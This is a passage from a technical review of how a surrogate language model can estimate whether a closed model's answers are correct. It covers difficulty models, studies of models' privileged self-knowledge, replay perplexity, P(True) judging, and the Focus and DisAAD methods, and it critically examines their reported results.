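where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Exam designers use the same formula, known as the Rasch model, to relate a student's ability to the difficulty of a question.

Both quantities fall steadily as d rises, so they rank the questions in the same order. The surrogate's ability does not affect this ranking. Even a very weak surrogate, with low confidence on almost everything, is more confident on the easier questions, and AUROC depends only on the order. Recalibration can then correct the confidence values. In this idealized world, the surrogate's confidence would rank GPT-4's answers just as well as GPT-4's true chance of being right on each question would.

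Multiple-choice questions complicate this. With four options, a model that has no idea still has a one in four chance of being right, and the probability of its top choice can never fall below 0.25. Adding this floor changes the surrogate's confidence to

0.25 + 0.75 × s(a_S − d)

The table uses a surrogate with ability 0 and a target with ability 3. The target can also guess, so the last column adds the same floor to its chance of knowing the answer.

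| Difficulty | Surrogate's confidence, no floor | Surrogate's confidence, with floor | Target's chance of knowing the answer | Target's chance of being right, with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

The surrogate's confidence changes most where the target hardly ever fails, and has flattened out where the target starts to fail. Between the two easiest levels, the surrogate's confidence drops by 0.35 while the target's chance of being right drops by 0.08. Between the two hardest levels, the surrogate's confidence drops by 0.03 while the target's chance of being right drops by 0.29.

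The ranking is still correct, so the floor would do no harm if the surrogate's confidence depended on difficulty alone. Real confidences also vary with wording, the order of the options and much else. Suppose this variation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The surrogate would still almost always rank a question of difficulty −1 above one of difficulty 1, but it would rank a question of difficulty 3 above one of difficulty 5 only about two thirds of the time.

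How much this costs depends on the mix of questions. With equal numbers at all four levels, a perfect ranking by difficulty gives an AUROC of 0.84 for the target's answers. If the surrogate can't separate the two hardest levels at all, the AUROC falls to 0.80, which is a modest loss. On a test with only the two hardest levels, it falls from 0.64 to 0.50, or pure chance. A surrogate could therefore look good on a broad benchmark and be useless on the difficult questions for which someone would pay for a strong model. (A later section covers failures that researchers have observed on hard questions.)

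The 2023 results are consistent with this explanation. Llama 2's confidence ranked answers less well as the target got stronger. It was also much too low for GPT-4 on easy questions, just as the surrogate's confidence is too low in the table's second row (0.45 against 0.91). But three targets are too few to rule out other explanations.

### What another model's confidence can't show

The simple model assumes that a question is equally hard for everyone apart from differences in overall ability. In practice, one model may have seen a fact many times in training that another never saw. A further term u, which varies from question to question and is specific to the target, can represent this:

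P(target knows the answer) = s(a_T − d + u)

Suppose two questions both have difficulty 1, but u is +2 on the first and −2 on the second. With guessing included, the target's chance of being right is 0.99 on the first and 0.63 on the second, while the surrogate's confidence is 0.45 on both. The surrogate's confidence also moves up and down because of its own quirks, which are unrelated to the target.

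A surrogate trained on the target's graded answers can recover part of u. If the target is weak in contract law, the graded answers will show it, and the surrogate can lower its score for all questions about contracts. But if the target lacks one fact in a field it otherwise knows well, the question contains no sign of the gap, so any surrogate's answer-blind score cannot reflect that part of u.

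The Colombian law results suggest that such differences are common. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and often outnumbered those that were right.

### Does a model have private information about its own errors?

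A surrogate cannot capture all of u, but the target's own hidden states might, because a model that has stored a fact may process a question about it differently from a model that hasn't. If so, users of a closed model, who cannot see its hidden states, would lack information that no surrogate could provide.

To test for such information, often called privileged knowledge, researchers train two predictors on the same record of the target's right and wrong answers. They build one on the target itself (self-prediction) and the other on a different model (cross-prediction), then check which better predicts the target's errors on new questions.

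In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different training data. They fine-tuned each model to estimate, from a trivia question alone, whether it would answer correctly. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average estimate was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On the 826 that only B got right, B's was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. The estimates therefore contained only a little information specific to each model. When the researchers also trained each model to predict whether the other would answer correctly, B predicted its own correctness better than A did (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but both predicted A's equally well (0.863).

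Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the comparison with larger and newer models. Two open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, wrote free-form answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model graded them using the reference answers. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to predict its own correctness and the other's, using about 10,000 graded examples for training and about 3,500 for testing. The predictor received only the question in one condition, and both the question and the target model's full answer in the other.

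| Target | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUROC, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B (itself) | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B (itself) | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

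Xiao and colleagues emphasize that Llama was no better than Qwen at classifying Llama's answers as right or wrong, with 77.6% accuracy against 78.2%. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that labeled every answer "right" would have done about as well as either. The AUROCs (0.747 and 0.753) are better evidence that both predictors had learned something and that Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

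Qwen predicted its own errors better than Llama predicted them, with an AUROC 0.031 higher. This could mean that Qwen has some private information about its errors or that it is the better predictor in general. Averaging the self-prediction gap over both targets cancels general differences between the predictors and leaves a self-prediction advantage of about 0.013. The same calculation on the smaller models in the paper gives 0.009 for Llama3.1-8B paired with Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Qwen3-8B. With 3,500 test questions, a single AUROC has a sampling error of about 0.01. The results are therefore consistent with the models having little or no private information about their own errors.

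When the predictors could read the answer, the self-prediction gap became negative on average. Qwen's AUROC for Llama's answers rose to 0.875, but Llama's AUROC for its own answers rose only to 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen got 83.5% of the MMLU questions right. Shared errors probably contribute too, because a model checking its own wrong answer relies on the same mistaken knowledge that produced it and so has trouble catching the error.

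Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern without any training. Qwen3-8B ranked the answers of four other small models better than those models ranked their own. On Mistral-7B's answers, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral-7B itself. They concluded that a predictor doesn't need to be built on the model whose errors it predicts, and then trained a single model to predict the errors of many.

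### Where a small self-advantage appears

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that tests like these can hide private information. They studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added a larger one, Qwen-3-32B, in some comparisons. They trained each probe on the hidden states one model produced after reading a question, to predict either that model's correctness or another's.

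On the full test sets, the results matched those of Xiao and colleagues. On three sets of factual questions, the AUROC of the target's own probe, averaged over layers, differed from that of the best probe on another model by −0.014 to +0.021. On two sets of mathematics problems, the target's own probe was never clearly better.

Much of the predictive information was in the question itself. Probes on an embedding model, which turns text into numerical representations and doesn't answer questions, did nearly as well as the target's own probes on factual questions and equally well on mathematics. When the researchers removed everything from the questions except names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on factual questions. A plausible reason is that models tend to answer more accurately about things that appear often in training text, and different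 developers train on much of the same text. The difficulty of a factual question would then depend largely on how often its subject appears in that text.

The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that only predicts when the other model is right would also do well on the target. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the target's own probe did better on factual questions, usually by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC when averaged over layers, and by up to 0.081 at the best layer. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving stored facts. On mathematics, the target's own probe still had no consistent advantage.

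In the simple model, u seems to be larger for factual recall than for mathematics. Success at factual recall depends on which facts a model has stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem seems to come mostly from its structure, which is given to every model.

These selected questions show that the target's hidden states contain some information that the other models' hidden states lack. But the full test sets better measure how much a user loses by relying on a surrogate, and there the loss was at most about 0.02 when averaged over layers. The selection puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any information the probe carries about that model's own success now makes its predictions worse. A user also can't pick out these questions in advance without knowing which answers are right.

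### Do studies of introspection contradict this?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found a much larger self-advantage. They asked models about their own behavior in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their response would be or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They fine-tuned one model on facts about its own behavior and a second model on the same facts, then tested both on new kinds of questions.

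Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself.

This does not conflict with the results on correctness, because the tasks differ, as Binder and colleagues point out. The second character of an answer is a simple function of the answer, so a model can in principle work out what it would write and read off the character. No other model can do this as reliably. Whether the answer is correct also depends on the facts, to which the model has no special access. If a model has stored a false belief, working out its own answer will just reproduce it.

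The advantage was also narrow. The models couldn't beat simple guessing when asked about longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. On this task, Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides further evidence of a self-advantage in predicting behavior. A model's explanations of its own choices helped predict what it would do in other cases, and they helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. Again, the study tested predictions of what a model would do, not of whether it would be right.

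Other researchers doubt that even these results require special access. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared what 21 open models reported about grammar and word choice with the probabilities they assigned. A model's reports matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. On this view, a model predicts itself well only because no other model is as similar to it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling others, but does not take this as evidence that they are aware of their own processing.

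Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reexamined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the input text matched the models' performance, so the models could also have relied on the text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence on privileged access as mixed.

Much of this dispute is about how a model arrives at its reports, which matters less for confidence estimation. A user only needs to know whether the target has information about its errors that a surrogate lacks. Similarity between the two models would matter even if Song and colleagues are right, because a surrogate that closely resembled the target would capture most of what the target could report about itself.

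Two features of the correctness experiments limit how far they apply to closed models. First, the predictors in the main comparisons learned how accurate the target was, and where it was weak, from thousands of its graded answers. Llama 2's raw probabilities in 2023 involved no such training. Second, most comparisons paired models of similar strength, whereas a user of a leading closed model will often have a weaker surrogate.

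Training can remove the guessing floor, since a trained predictor can output any value between 0 and 1. But the surrogate's hidden states must still differ between hard questions and very hard ones. One comparison by Xiao and colleagues suggests that a much weaker surrogate may predict errors less accurately. After training, Gemma3-27B classified its own answers as right or wrong with 82.5% accuracy. Gemma3-4B, trained the same way and given the same answers, reached 79.4%, barely more than the 78.8% it would have scored by labeling every answer "right".

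## How can a surrogate score the particular answer the target gave?

An answer-blind score gives the physician the same number whether the target says the drugs interact or says they don't. It therefore ties every pair of right and wrong answers to the same question, so its AUROC over such pairs is exactly 0.5, however good the surrogate is.

When the target answers each question once, the loss is smaller because hard questions still produce more errors, but it can be large. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, a Qwen model trained on thousands of graded answers ranked Llama's answers much better when it could read them. The methods below use the target's answer but need no grades.

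### Replaying the answer

The most direct method is to put the target's answer after the question and run the surrogate over the combined text once. The surrogate writes nothing. At each position in the answer, the user looks up the probability that the surrogate gives to the token that actually comes next. For an answer of T tokens, the average log-probability is

ℓ(x, y) = (1/T) × Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

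where p_S is the surrogate's probability. Values closer to zero mean higher confidence. Many papers report the perplexity, e^(−ℓ), instead. If every token in the answer has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4.

Dividing by T stops long answers from scoring badly just because they are long. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each multiply to only 0.11, which is less than the probability of a single token at 0.3. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) normalizes scores this way to avoid favoring short options on multiple-choice questions. But averaging can hide an error. Suppose a ten-token answer wrongly says that the drugs do "not" interact, and the surrogate gives "not" a probability of 0.05 and every other token 0.9. The geometric mean is 0.67 per token, so this answer scores higher than a correct but unusually worded one whose tokens all have a probability of 0.65.

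Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the surrogate assigns to the answer without the question. A rare drug name has a low probability with or without the question, so the subtraction cancels much of the penalty for rare words. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) scores answer options by the sum, by the mean and with this correction.

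The target and the surrogate may split text into tokens differently. This matters little with one surrogate, since the user has only the target's text and the surrogate splits it by its own rules. Comparing several surrogates is harder. If one treats a drug name as a single token and another splits it into four, the name gets more weight in the second model's average. *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares the perplexities of several specialized models, avoids this by computing perplexity over whole words.

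Some methods use the surrogate's entropy at each position instead of the probability of the target's token:

H_t = −Σ_v p_S(v | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁) × log p_S(v | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends this entropy for closed models as an option that takes little compute. H_t depends on the question and the earlier part of the answer, but not on y_t itself. A one-token answer therefore gets the same entropy whichever token the target gave. In a longer answer, a wrong token can change only the entropies that come after it.

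Replay also works poorly when the target reasons before it answers. Suppose a target works through a dose calculation in 2,000 hidden tokens and returns "37.5 mg". The surrogate has to assign a probability to that number immediately after the question. The probability may be low even if the surrogate would have reached the same number by working through the problem. If the provider hides the target's reasoning, the user can't give it to the surrogate. The surrogate could write its own reasoning before scoring the answer, but this takes far more compute than a single pass and comes close to checking whether the two models agree, which a later section covers.

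### Early results on long passages

Replay did badly in its first prominent test. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators labeled 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely made up. GPT-3's API still returned token probabilities, so the researchers could compare them with those of a surrogate, LLaMA-30B, from the generation before Llama 2.

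The area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR) measures how well each score detects wrong sentences. A random score gets an AUC-PR equal to the share of wrong sentences, here 0.730. GPT-3's average log-probability scored 0.832, compared with 0.754 for LLaMA's average log-probability and 0.808 for LLaMA's entropy. For whole passages, the correlation with the annotators' scores was 0.57 for GPT-3's log-probabilities, 0.22 for LLaMA's and 0.34 for LLaMA's entropy.

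Weaker surrogates tended to give lower probabilities to the more accurate passages. With average log-probability, seven of the nine surrogates had a negative correlation with the annotators' scores, as low as −0.39 for GPT-J. Manakul and colleagues suggest that models differ in how they write, so even common words can get a low probability when the text is unlike what the surrogate would have written. This explains a weak correlation better than a negative one. Accurate passages may also contain more specific names and dates, which a weak model cannot predict.

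The paper's own method, also called SelfCheckGPT, instead compares each sentence with 20 further samples from the target. In its best version, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. This version reached an AUC-PR of 0.934 and a correlation of 0.78.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, argued that the problem was how Manakul and colleagues had combined the surrogate's token scores. Their method, Focus, starts from a score that adds the two signals for each token tᵢ:

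hᵢ = −log p_S(tᵢ) + 2^(Hᵢ)

Hᵢ is the entropy in bits, and 2^(Hᵢ) can be read as the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. A higher hᵢ means more doubt. Focus then makes three changes.

It averages only over keywords (names, dates and other nouns), because errors in generated text most often involve named entities.

It also carries doubt forward from earlier keywords. One passage falsely says that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Olympics, then repeats the claim. The surrogate gives "2012" a much higher probability the second time, because the year is already in the text. Focus therefore adds a penalty to each keyword's score:

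ĥᵢ = hᵢ + γ × Σ_{j<i} wᵢⱼ × ĥⱼ

The weights wᵢⱼ come from the surrogate's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. The researchers set γ to 0.9. In another passage, a sentence about an Indian politician repeats the one before it but changes the year from 1951 to 1952. The penalty raises the later sentence's score from 1.4 to 53.5.

The last change adjusts the probabilities themselves. After "was born in", a model may divide its probability between towns and years, so even the correct year gets a low probability. Focus inserts a label such as "date" before each named entity, which shifts most of the probability to dates. It also raises the probabilities of rare words relative to common ones.

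The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time to LLaMA-30B's scores.

| Score | AUC-PR for wrong sentences | Correlation for whole passages |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.821 | 0.51 |
| + keywords only | 0.830 | 0.56 |
| + penalty from earlier keywords | 0.867 | 0.59 |
| + entity labels | 0.889 | 0.77 |
| + correction for rare words | 0.898 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3's own average log-probability | 0.832 | 0.57 |
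| SelfCheckGPT, best version | 0.934 | 0.78 |

Entity labels produced most of the improvement in correlation. With all the changes, the surrogate beat GPT-3's raw probabilities, though the same corrections might have improved GPT-3's probabilities too. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because GPT-3's API did not return attention weights or full probabilities. They also left the best version of SelfCheckGPT out of their comparison, saying it appeared at about the same time as their work. That version did better than Focus on both measures, but it needed extra samples.

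Focus's gains have not carried over well to other tests. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) applies Focus to an open model's own answers on 12 datasets. It measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the least certain ones are discarded, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. For Falcon-3 10B, Focus averaged 0.392 and plain perplexity 0.385. *HalluEntity* (2025) found that five uncertainty-based methods, including Focus, flagged too much correct text and were poor at locating errors. Focus may have done well in 2023 partly because the biographies it was tested on are full of names and dates.

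### Newer results on short answers

Replay works better on short answers, where wording matters less. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested it on seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. One model answered, and another, the surrogate, computed the answer's perplexity and its own average entropy at the answer's token positions. On MMLU, the surrogate's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy, and its AUROC was higher for 12 of the 15 model pairs.

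The table gives some individual results. TriviaQA appears twice, with and without a supporting text, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems with written-out solutions.

| Test | Answering model | Surrogate | AUROC, answering model's own perplexity | AUROC, surrogate's perplexity | AUROC, surrogate's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.556 | 0.841 | 0.583 |
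| MMLU | OLMo 7B | Qwen 7B | 0.599 | 0.896 | 0.697 |
| TriviaQA with text | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | 0.885 | 0.825 | 0.922 |
| TriviaQA with text | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 0.772 | 0.875 |
| TriviaQA, no text | Llama 1B | Llama 3 8B | 0.851 | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| TriviaQA, no text | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 0.851 | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| GSM8K | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 0.531 | 0.652 | 0.659 |

Entropy did much worse than perplexity on MMLU, as one would expect if the answers are only about one token long and entropy barely depends on which answer the target gave. The gap narrowed or reversed on several other tests, where answers are longer and more varied in wording.

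The choice of surrogate also mattered. Llama 3 8B was an excellent surrogate for the 1B Llama's trivia answers, while scoring them with Qwen 7B worked less well than using the 1B model's own perplexity. Llama 3 8B was more accurate than Qwen 7B on these questions (67% against 59%), but models from the same family may also word their answers more similarly, which would reduce the problem that Manakul and colleagues described.

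On GSM8K, replay made poor use of the surrogate's ability to solve the problems. Qwen 7B solved 90% of them, so comparing its final answers with the 1B model's would have exposed most of the errors. Its perplexity on the 1B model's solutions reached an AUROC of only 0.652, probably because most tokens in a written solution are wording or correct steps. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that comparing answers ranks them better, but say it takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as a single pass.

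In every pair in the table, the surrogate was more accurate than the target, whereas a leading closed model is usually more accurate than its surrogate. Gorbett and Jana found no relationship on MMLU between the accuracy gap and the AUROC, but none of their pairs had a target far stronger than its surrogate.

### Asking the surrogate whether the answer is true

The surrogate can also judge the answer directly. The user shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two words at the first position of the reply. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the score as

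C(x, y) = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If "True" has a probability of 0.30 and "False" 0.10, the score is 0.75. The remaining 0.60 belongs to other words and drops out.

A P(True) score depends on which tokens count as "True" and "False". *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) checks each word with and without a capital letter and a leading space, and uses the highest-scoring version. It keeps the English words even when the instruction is in another language. Both are single tokens in all ten tokenizers it examines. In French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, most of the tokenizers split at least one of the translated words, so the probability of the first token would cover only part of the word.

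This method avoids the wording problem, but it relies on the surrogate's ability to judge answers without training. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which introduced the method for models judging their own answers, found that scores obtained without training were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5.

Results with a separate judge are mixed. Gorbett and Jana found it far less informative than perplexity on GSM8K. But in the study by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B without further training ranked other small models' answers better than those models did themselves. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear which explains the conflicting results. Fine-tuning on graded answers can make such judgments more reliable, as the next section explains.

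### Training the surrogate to imitate the target

If differences in wording distort the replayed probabilities, the surrogate can also be trained to write like the target. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DisAAD, which needs samples of the target's answers but no grades.

The researchers first collect prompts, half from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, and half from the benchmark they will test on. For each prompt, the target writes one answer at a temperature close to zero, which is approximately its most likely answer, and 14 more at a higher temperature. They discard answers that are very short or repetitive, then drop any prompt with fewer than ten usable answers. For each remaining prompt, they keep the near-zero-temperature answer and the nine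 others closest to it in meaning. One hundred prompts give 1,000 training examples.

This filter selects typical answers, correct or not. It also removes much of the evidence of the target's uncertainty. If the target gives one answer six times and a contradictory answer nine times, the filter may pass mostly one of the two to the surrogate. Some current APIs would block the first step because they don't allow a temperature close to zero.

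The surrogate, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters in the main experiments, then learns to predict the target's answers token by token. With N prompts and M answers per prompt, the loss is

L_task = −(1/NM) × Σ_i Σ_j Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

where i runs over prompts, j over answers and t over the tokens of each answer. The loss falls as the surrogate gives the target's tokens higher probabilities. The researchers freeze the surrogate's original weights and train small added matrices, a common technique known as LoRA.

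A second network, the discriminator, reads a question and an answer and estimates the probability D that the target wrote the answer. It is a version of the older and smaller model GPT-2. Its loss is

L_D = −average of log D(target's answers) − average of log(1 − D(surrogate's answers))

The surrogate gets a further loss for answers that the discriminator recognizes as imitations:

L = L_task + λ × L_reg, with L_reg = −average of log D(surrogate's answers)

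The constant λ sets the weight of this second part. Training alternates between the two networks, updating the discriminator twice for each update of the surrogate. Training has succeeded when the discriminator can hardly distinguish the two sets of answers.

Cui and colleagues also prove that a limited number of samples can approximate the target's distribution of answers to a given prompt. But the proof assumes random samples, while the filter keeps the most similar ones. The proof also doesn't cover prompts outside the training set, which are the ones users care about.

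A surrogate that imitated the target perfectly would also copy its confident mistakes, so more imitation is not always better. Gorbett and Jana's method works because the two models make different mistakes. Ideally, the surrogate would learn the target's wording but keep its own knowledge. DisAAD may come close to this because its 100 training prompts can teach the surrogate a lot about style and format but very little about which facts the target has stored. Its performance leveled off after about 50 prompts, which fits this explanation.

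### Turning logits into evidence

DisAAD runs the trained surrogate on the target's answer and uses the surrogate's logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities, rather than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* for models whose logits are available. They point out that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as 30 and 28 (0.88 and 0.12), because softmax depends only on the difference between logits.

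Ma and colleagues argue that the information lost in converting logits to probabilities matters. When asked to name a president, Llama 2 gave its most likely first name a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been correct. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can have equally spread-out probabilities. Ma and colleagues expect high logits for several tokens when many answers are correct, and low logits for all tokens when the model lacks the knowledge.

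To separate the two cases, DisAAD takes the K highest logits at each position, sets any negative ones to zero and treats the results, α₁ to α_K, as amounts of evidence. They define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of K probabilities is. The more evidence there is in total, the narrower this distribution. With α₀ as the sum of the α values, the two uncertainties are

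AU = −Σ_k (α_k / α₀) × (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1))

EU = K / Σ_k (α_k + 1)

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) measures how evenly the evidence is spread over the candidates. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high when there is little evidence overall. The symbol ψ denotes the digamma function. For whole numbers n, ψ(n + 1) equals h(n) minus a constant, where h(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The constant cancels in the formula, so you can compute AU by hand.

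Take K = 3 and two invented sets of logits, 12, 11, 10 and 4, 3, 2. For the second set, α₀ is 9, and

AU = (4/9) × (2.829 − 2.083) + (3/9) × (2.829 − 1.833) + (2/9) × (2.829 − 1.500) ≈ 0.96

EU = 3 / (5 + 4 + 3) = 0.25

The reliability of a token is R = −AU × EU, so values closer to zero are better.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three highest logits | 12, 11, 10 | 4, 3, 2 |
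| Probabilities among the three | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| AU | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| EU | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| R | −0.089 | −0.240 |

The probabilities are identical, but the second token is rated much less reliable because its logits are lower. The answer's score is the average R of its least reliable tokens, which made up 20% of the total in the experiments.

The example also shows weaknesses in DisAAD. The calculation doesn't use the token the target wrote, so R is the same whether the target wrote the candidate with a probability of 0.67 or the one with 0.09. As with entropy, a wrong token can affect the score only through the tokens that follow it, so the score for a one-token answer doesn't depend on which token the target gave.

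AU also changes little with the surrogate's certainty. With logits of 30, 10 and 8, softmax gives the first candidate a probability of almost 1, but AU is still 0.90, not far below its maximum of about 1.10 for three candidates. In these examples, R therefore depends mainly on the overall level of the logits.

It is debatable whether the overall level of the logits measures knowledge, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. Ma and colleagues respond by splitting the loss into several terms, some of which constrain the size of the logits. But a uniform shift leaves the total loss unchanged, so any changes it causes in the separate terms must cancel. The case for using logits therefore depends on how well they predict errors in practice.

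### How well does imitation work?

Cui and colleagues tested DisAAD on 800 questions each from TruthfulQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and TriviaQA. The table compares DisAAD's AUROC with those of two sampling methods, semantic entropy and EigV (which estimates the number of distinct answers among the samples). For the two open targets, the table also includes the evidence score computed from the target's own logits.

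| Target | Score | TruthfulQA | BioASQ | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Semantic entropy | 0.496 | 0.658 | 0.576 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4 | EigV | 0.661 | 0.639 | 0.559 | 0.620 |
| GPT-4 | DisAAD | 0.808 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.732 |
| Llama 2 70B | Semantic entropy | 0.539 | 0.599 | 0.658 | 0.599 |
| Llama 2 70B | Its own logits | 0.722 | 0.590 | 0.644 | 0.652 |
| Llama 2 70B | DisAAD | 0.802 | 0.705 | 0.650 | 0.719 |
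| Qwen3-32B | Its own logits | 0.660 | 0.645 | 0.752 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3-32B | DisAAD | 0.748 | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.700 |

The paper reports an 18.2% relative improvement over the best sampling baseline for GPT-4. The average AUROC rose by 0.112, from 0.620 to 0.732. The surrogate also beat the two open targets' own logits on average, but Qwen3-32B's logits were clearly better on TriviaQA, at 0.752 against 0.694 for the surrogate.

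The surrogate achieved most of its gain on TruthfulQA before it was trained to imitate the target. For GPT-4's answers, the same 3-billion-parameter surrogate had an AUROC of 0.778 without this training and 0.808 with it, so about 80% of the improvement over EigV was there before imitation. Imitation added 0.021 for Llama 2 and 0.025 for Qwen3-32B. With 800 questions, a single AUROC has a sampling error of around 0.016, so each gain from imitation is small relative to that error, although all three are positive.

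The evidence formulas also helped most on TruthfulQA. For GPT-4, they raised the AUROC from 0.737 with ordinary entropy to 0.808. On BioASQ and TriviaQA, the gains were only 0.013 and 0.006, and for Qwen3-32B, ordinary entropy was better on both of those sets. A language model judged the answers on those two sets, but a TruthfulQA answer counted as correct if BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text, gave it more than 0.5. The largest gains could therefore partly reflect how well the formulas predict similarity to the reference answers.

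A larger surrogate did not always help. For Llama 2's answers on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.777 with a 1-billion-parameter surrogate, 0.802 with 3 billion and 0.780 with 8 billion. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop from 3 billion to 8 billion to overconfidence in larger models, but a difference of 0.022 on one test is weak evidence that any particular size is best.

Some questions appear in both training and testing. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so if 50 supplied training prompts and 800 served as the test set, at least 33 were in both. The effect is probably small, since the surrogate learned only the target's answers to these questions, not whether those answers were right.

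The comparison with the sampling methods raises more serious doubts. On BioASQ, DisAAD and semantic entropy had similar AUROCs for GPT-4 (0.699 and 0.658), but their areas under the precision–recall curve were 0.874 and 0.578. That measure depends heavily on the share of answers in the class being detected, so such a large gap suggests that the two scores were computed on different sets of answers or with different classes counted as positive. The sampling baselines also look weak. Semantic entropy was no better than chance on TruthfulQA, and its answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes them more alike and leaves less disagreement to measure.

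The black-box comparison omits several obvious baselines: the target's stated confidence, agreement between the two models' answers, and a surrogate fine-tuned on graded answers. It also has no control in which the surrogate scores the question alone or its own answer, so the results don't show how much DisAAD gains from using the target's answer.

Stated confidence could be a strong competitor for newer targets. In Wang and Zhang's evaluation, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.787 on TriviaQA, compared with DisAAD's 0.689 for GPT-4. The targets and test conditions differ, so the comparison is rough. Cui and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and did not test a newer closed model or one that hides its reasoning.

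## How well can a surrogate be trained to predict the target's mistakes?

DisAAD trains a surrogate to imitate the target's answers without checking whether they are right. If the user can also grade a few thousand of those answers, the surrogate can learn to predict directly whether the target's answer is right.

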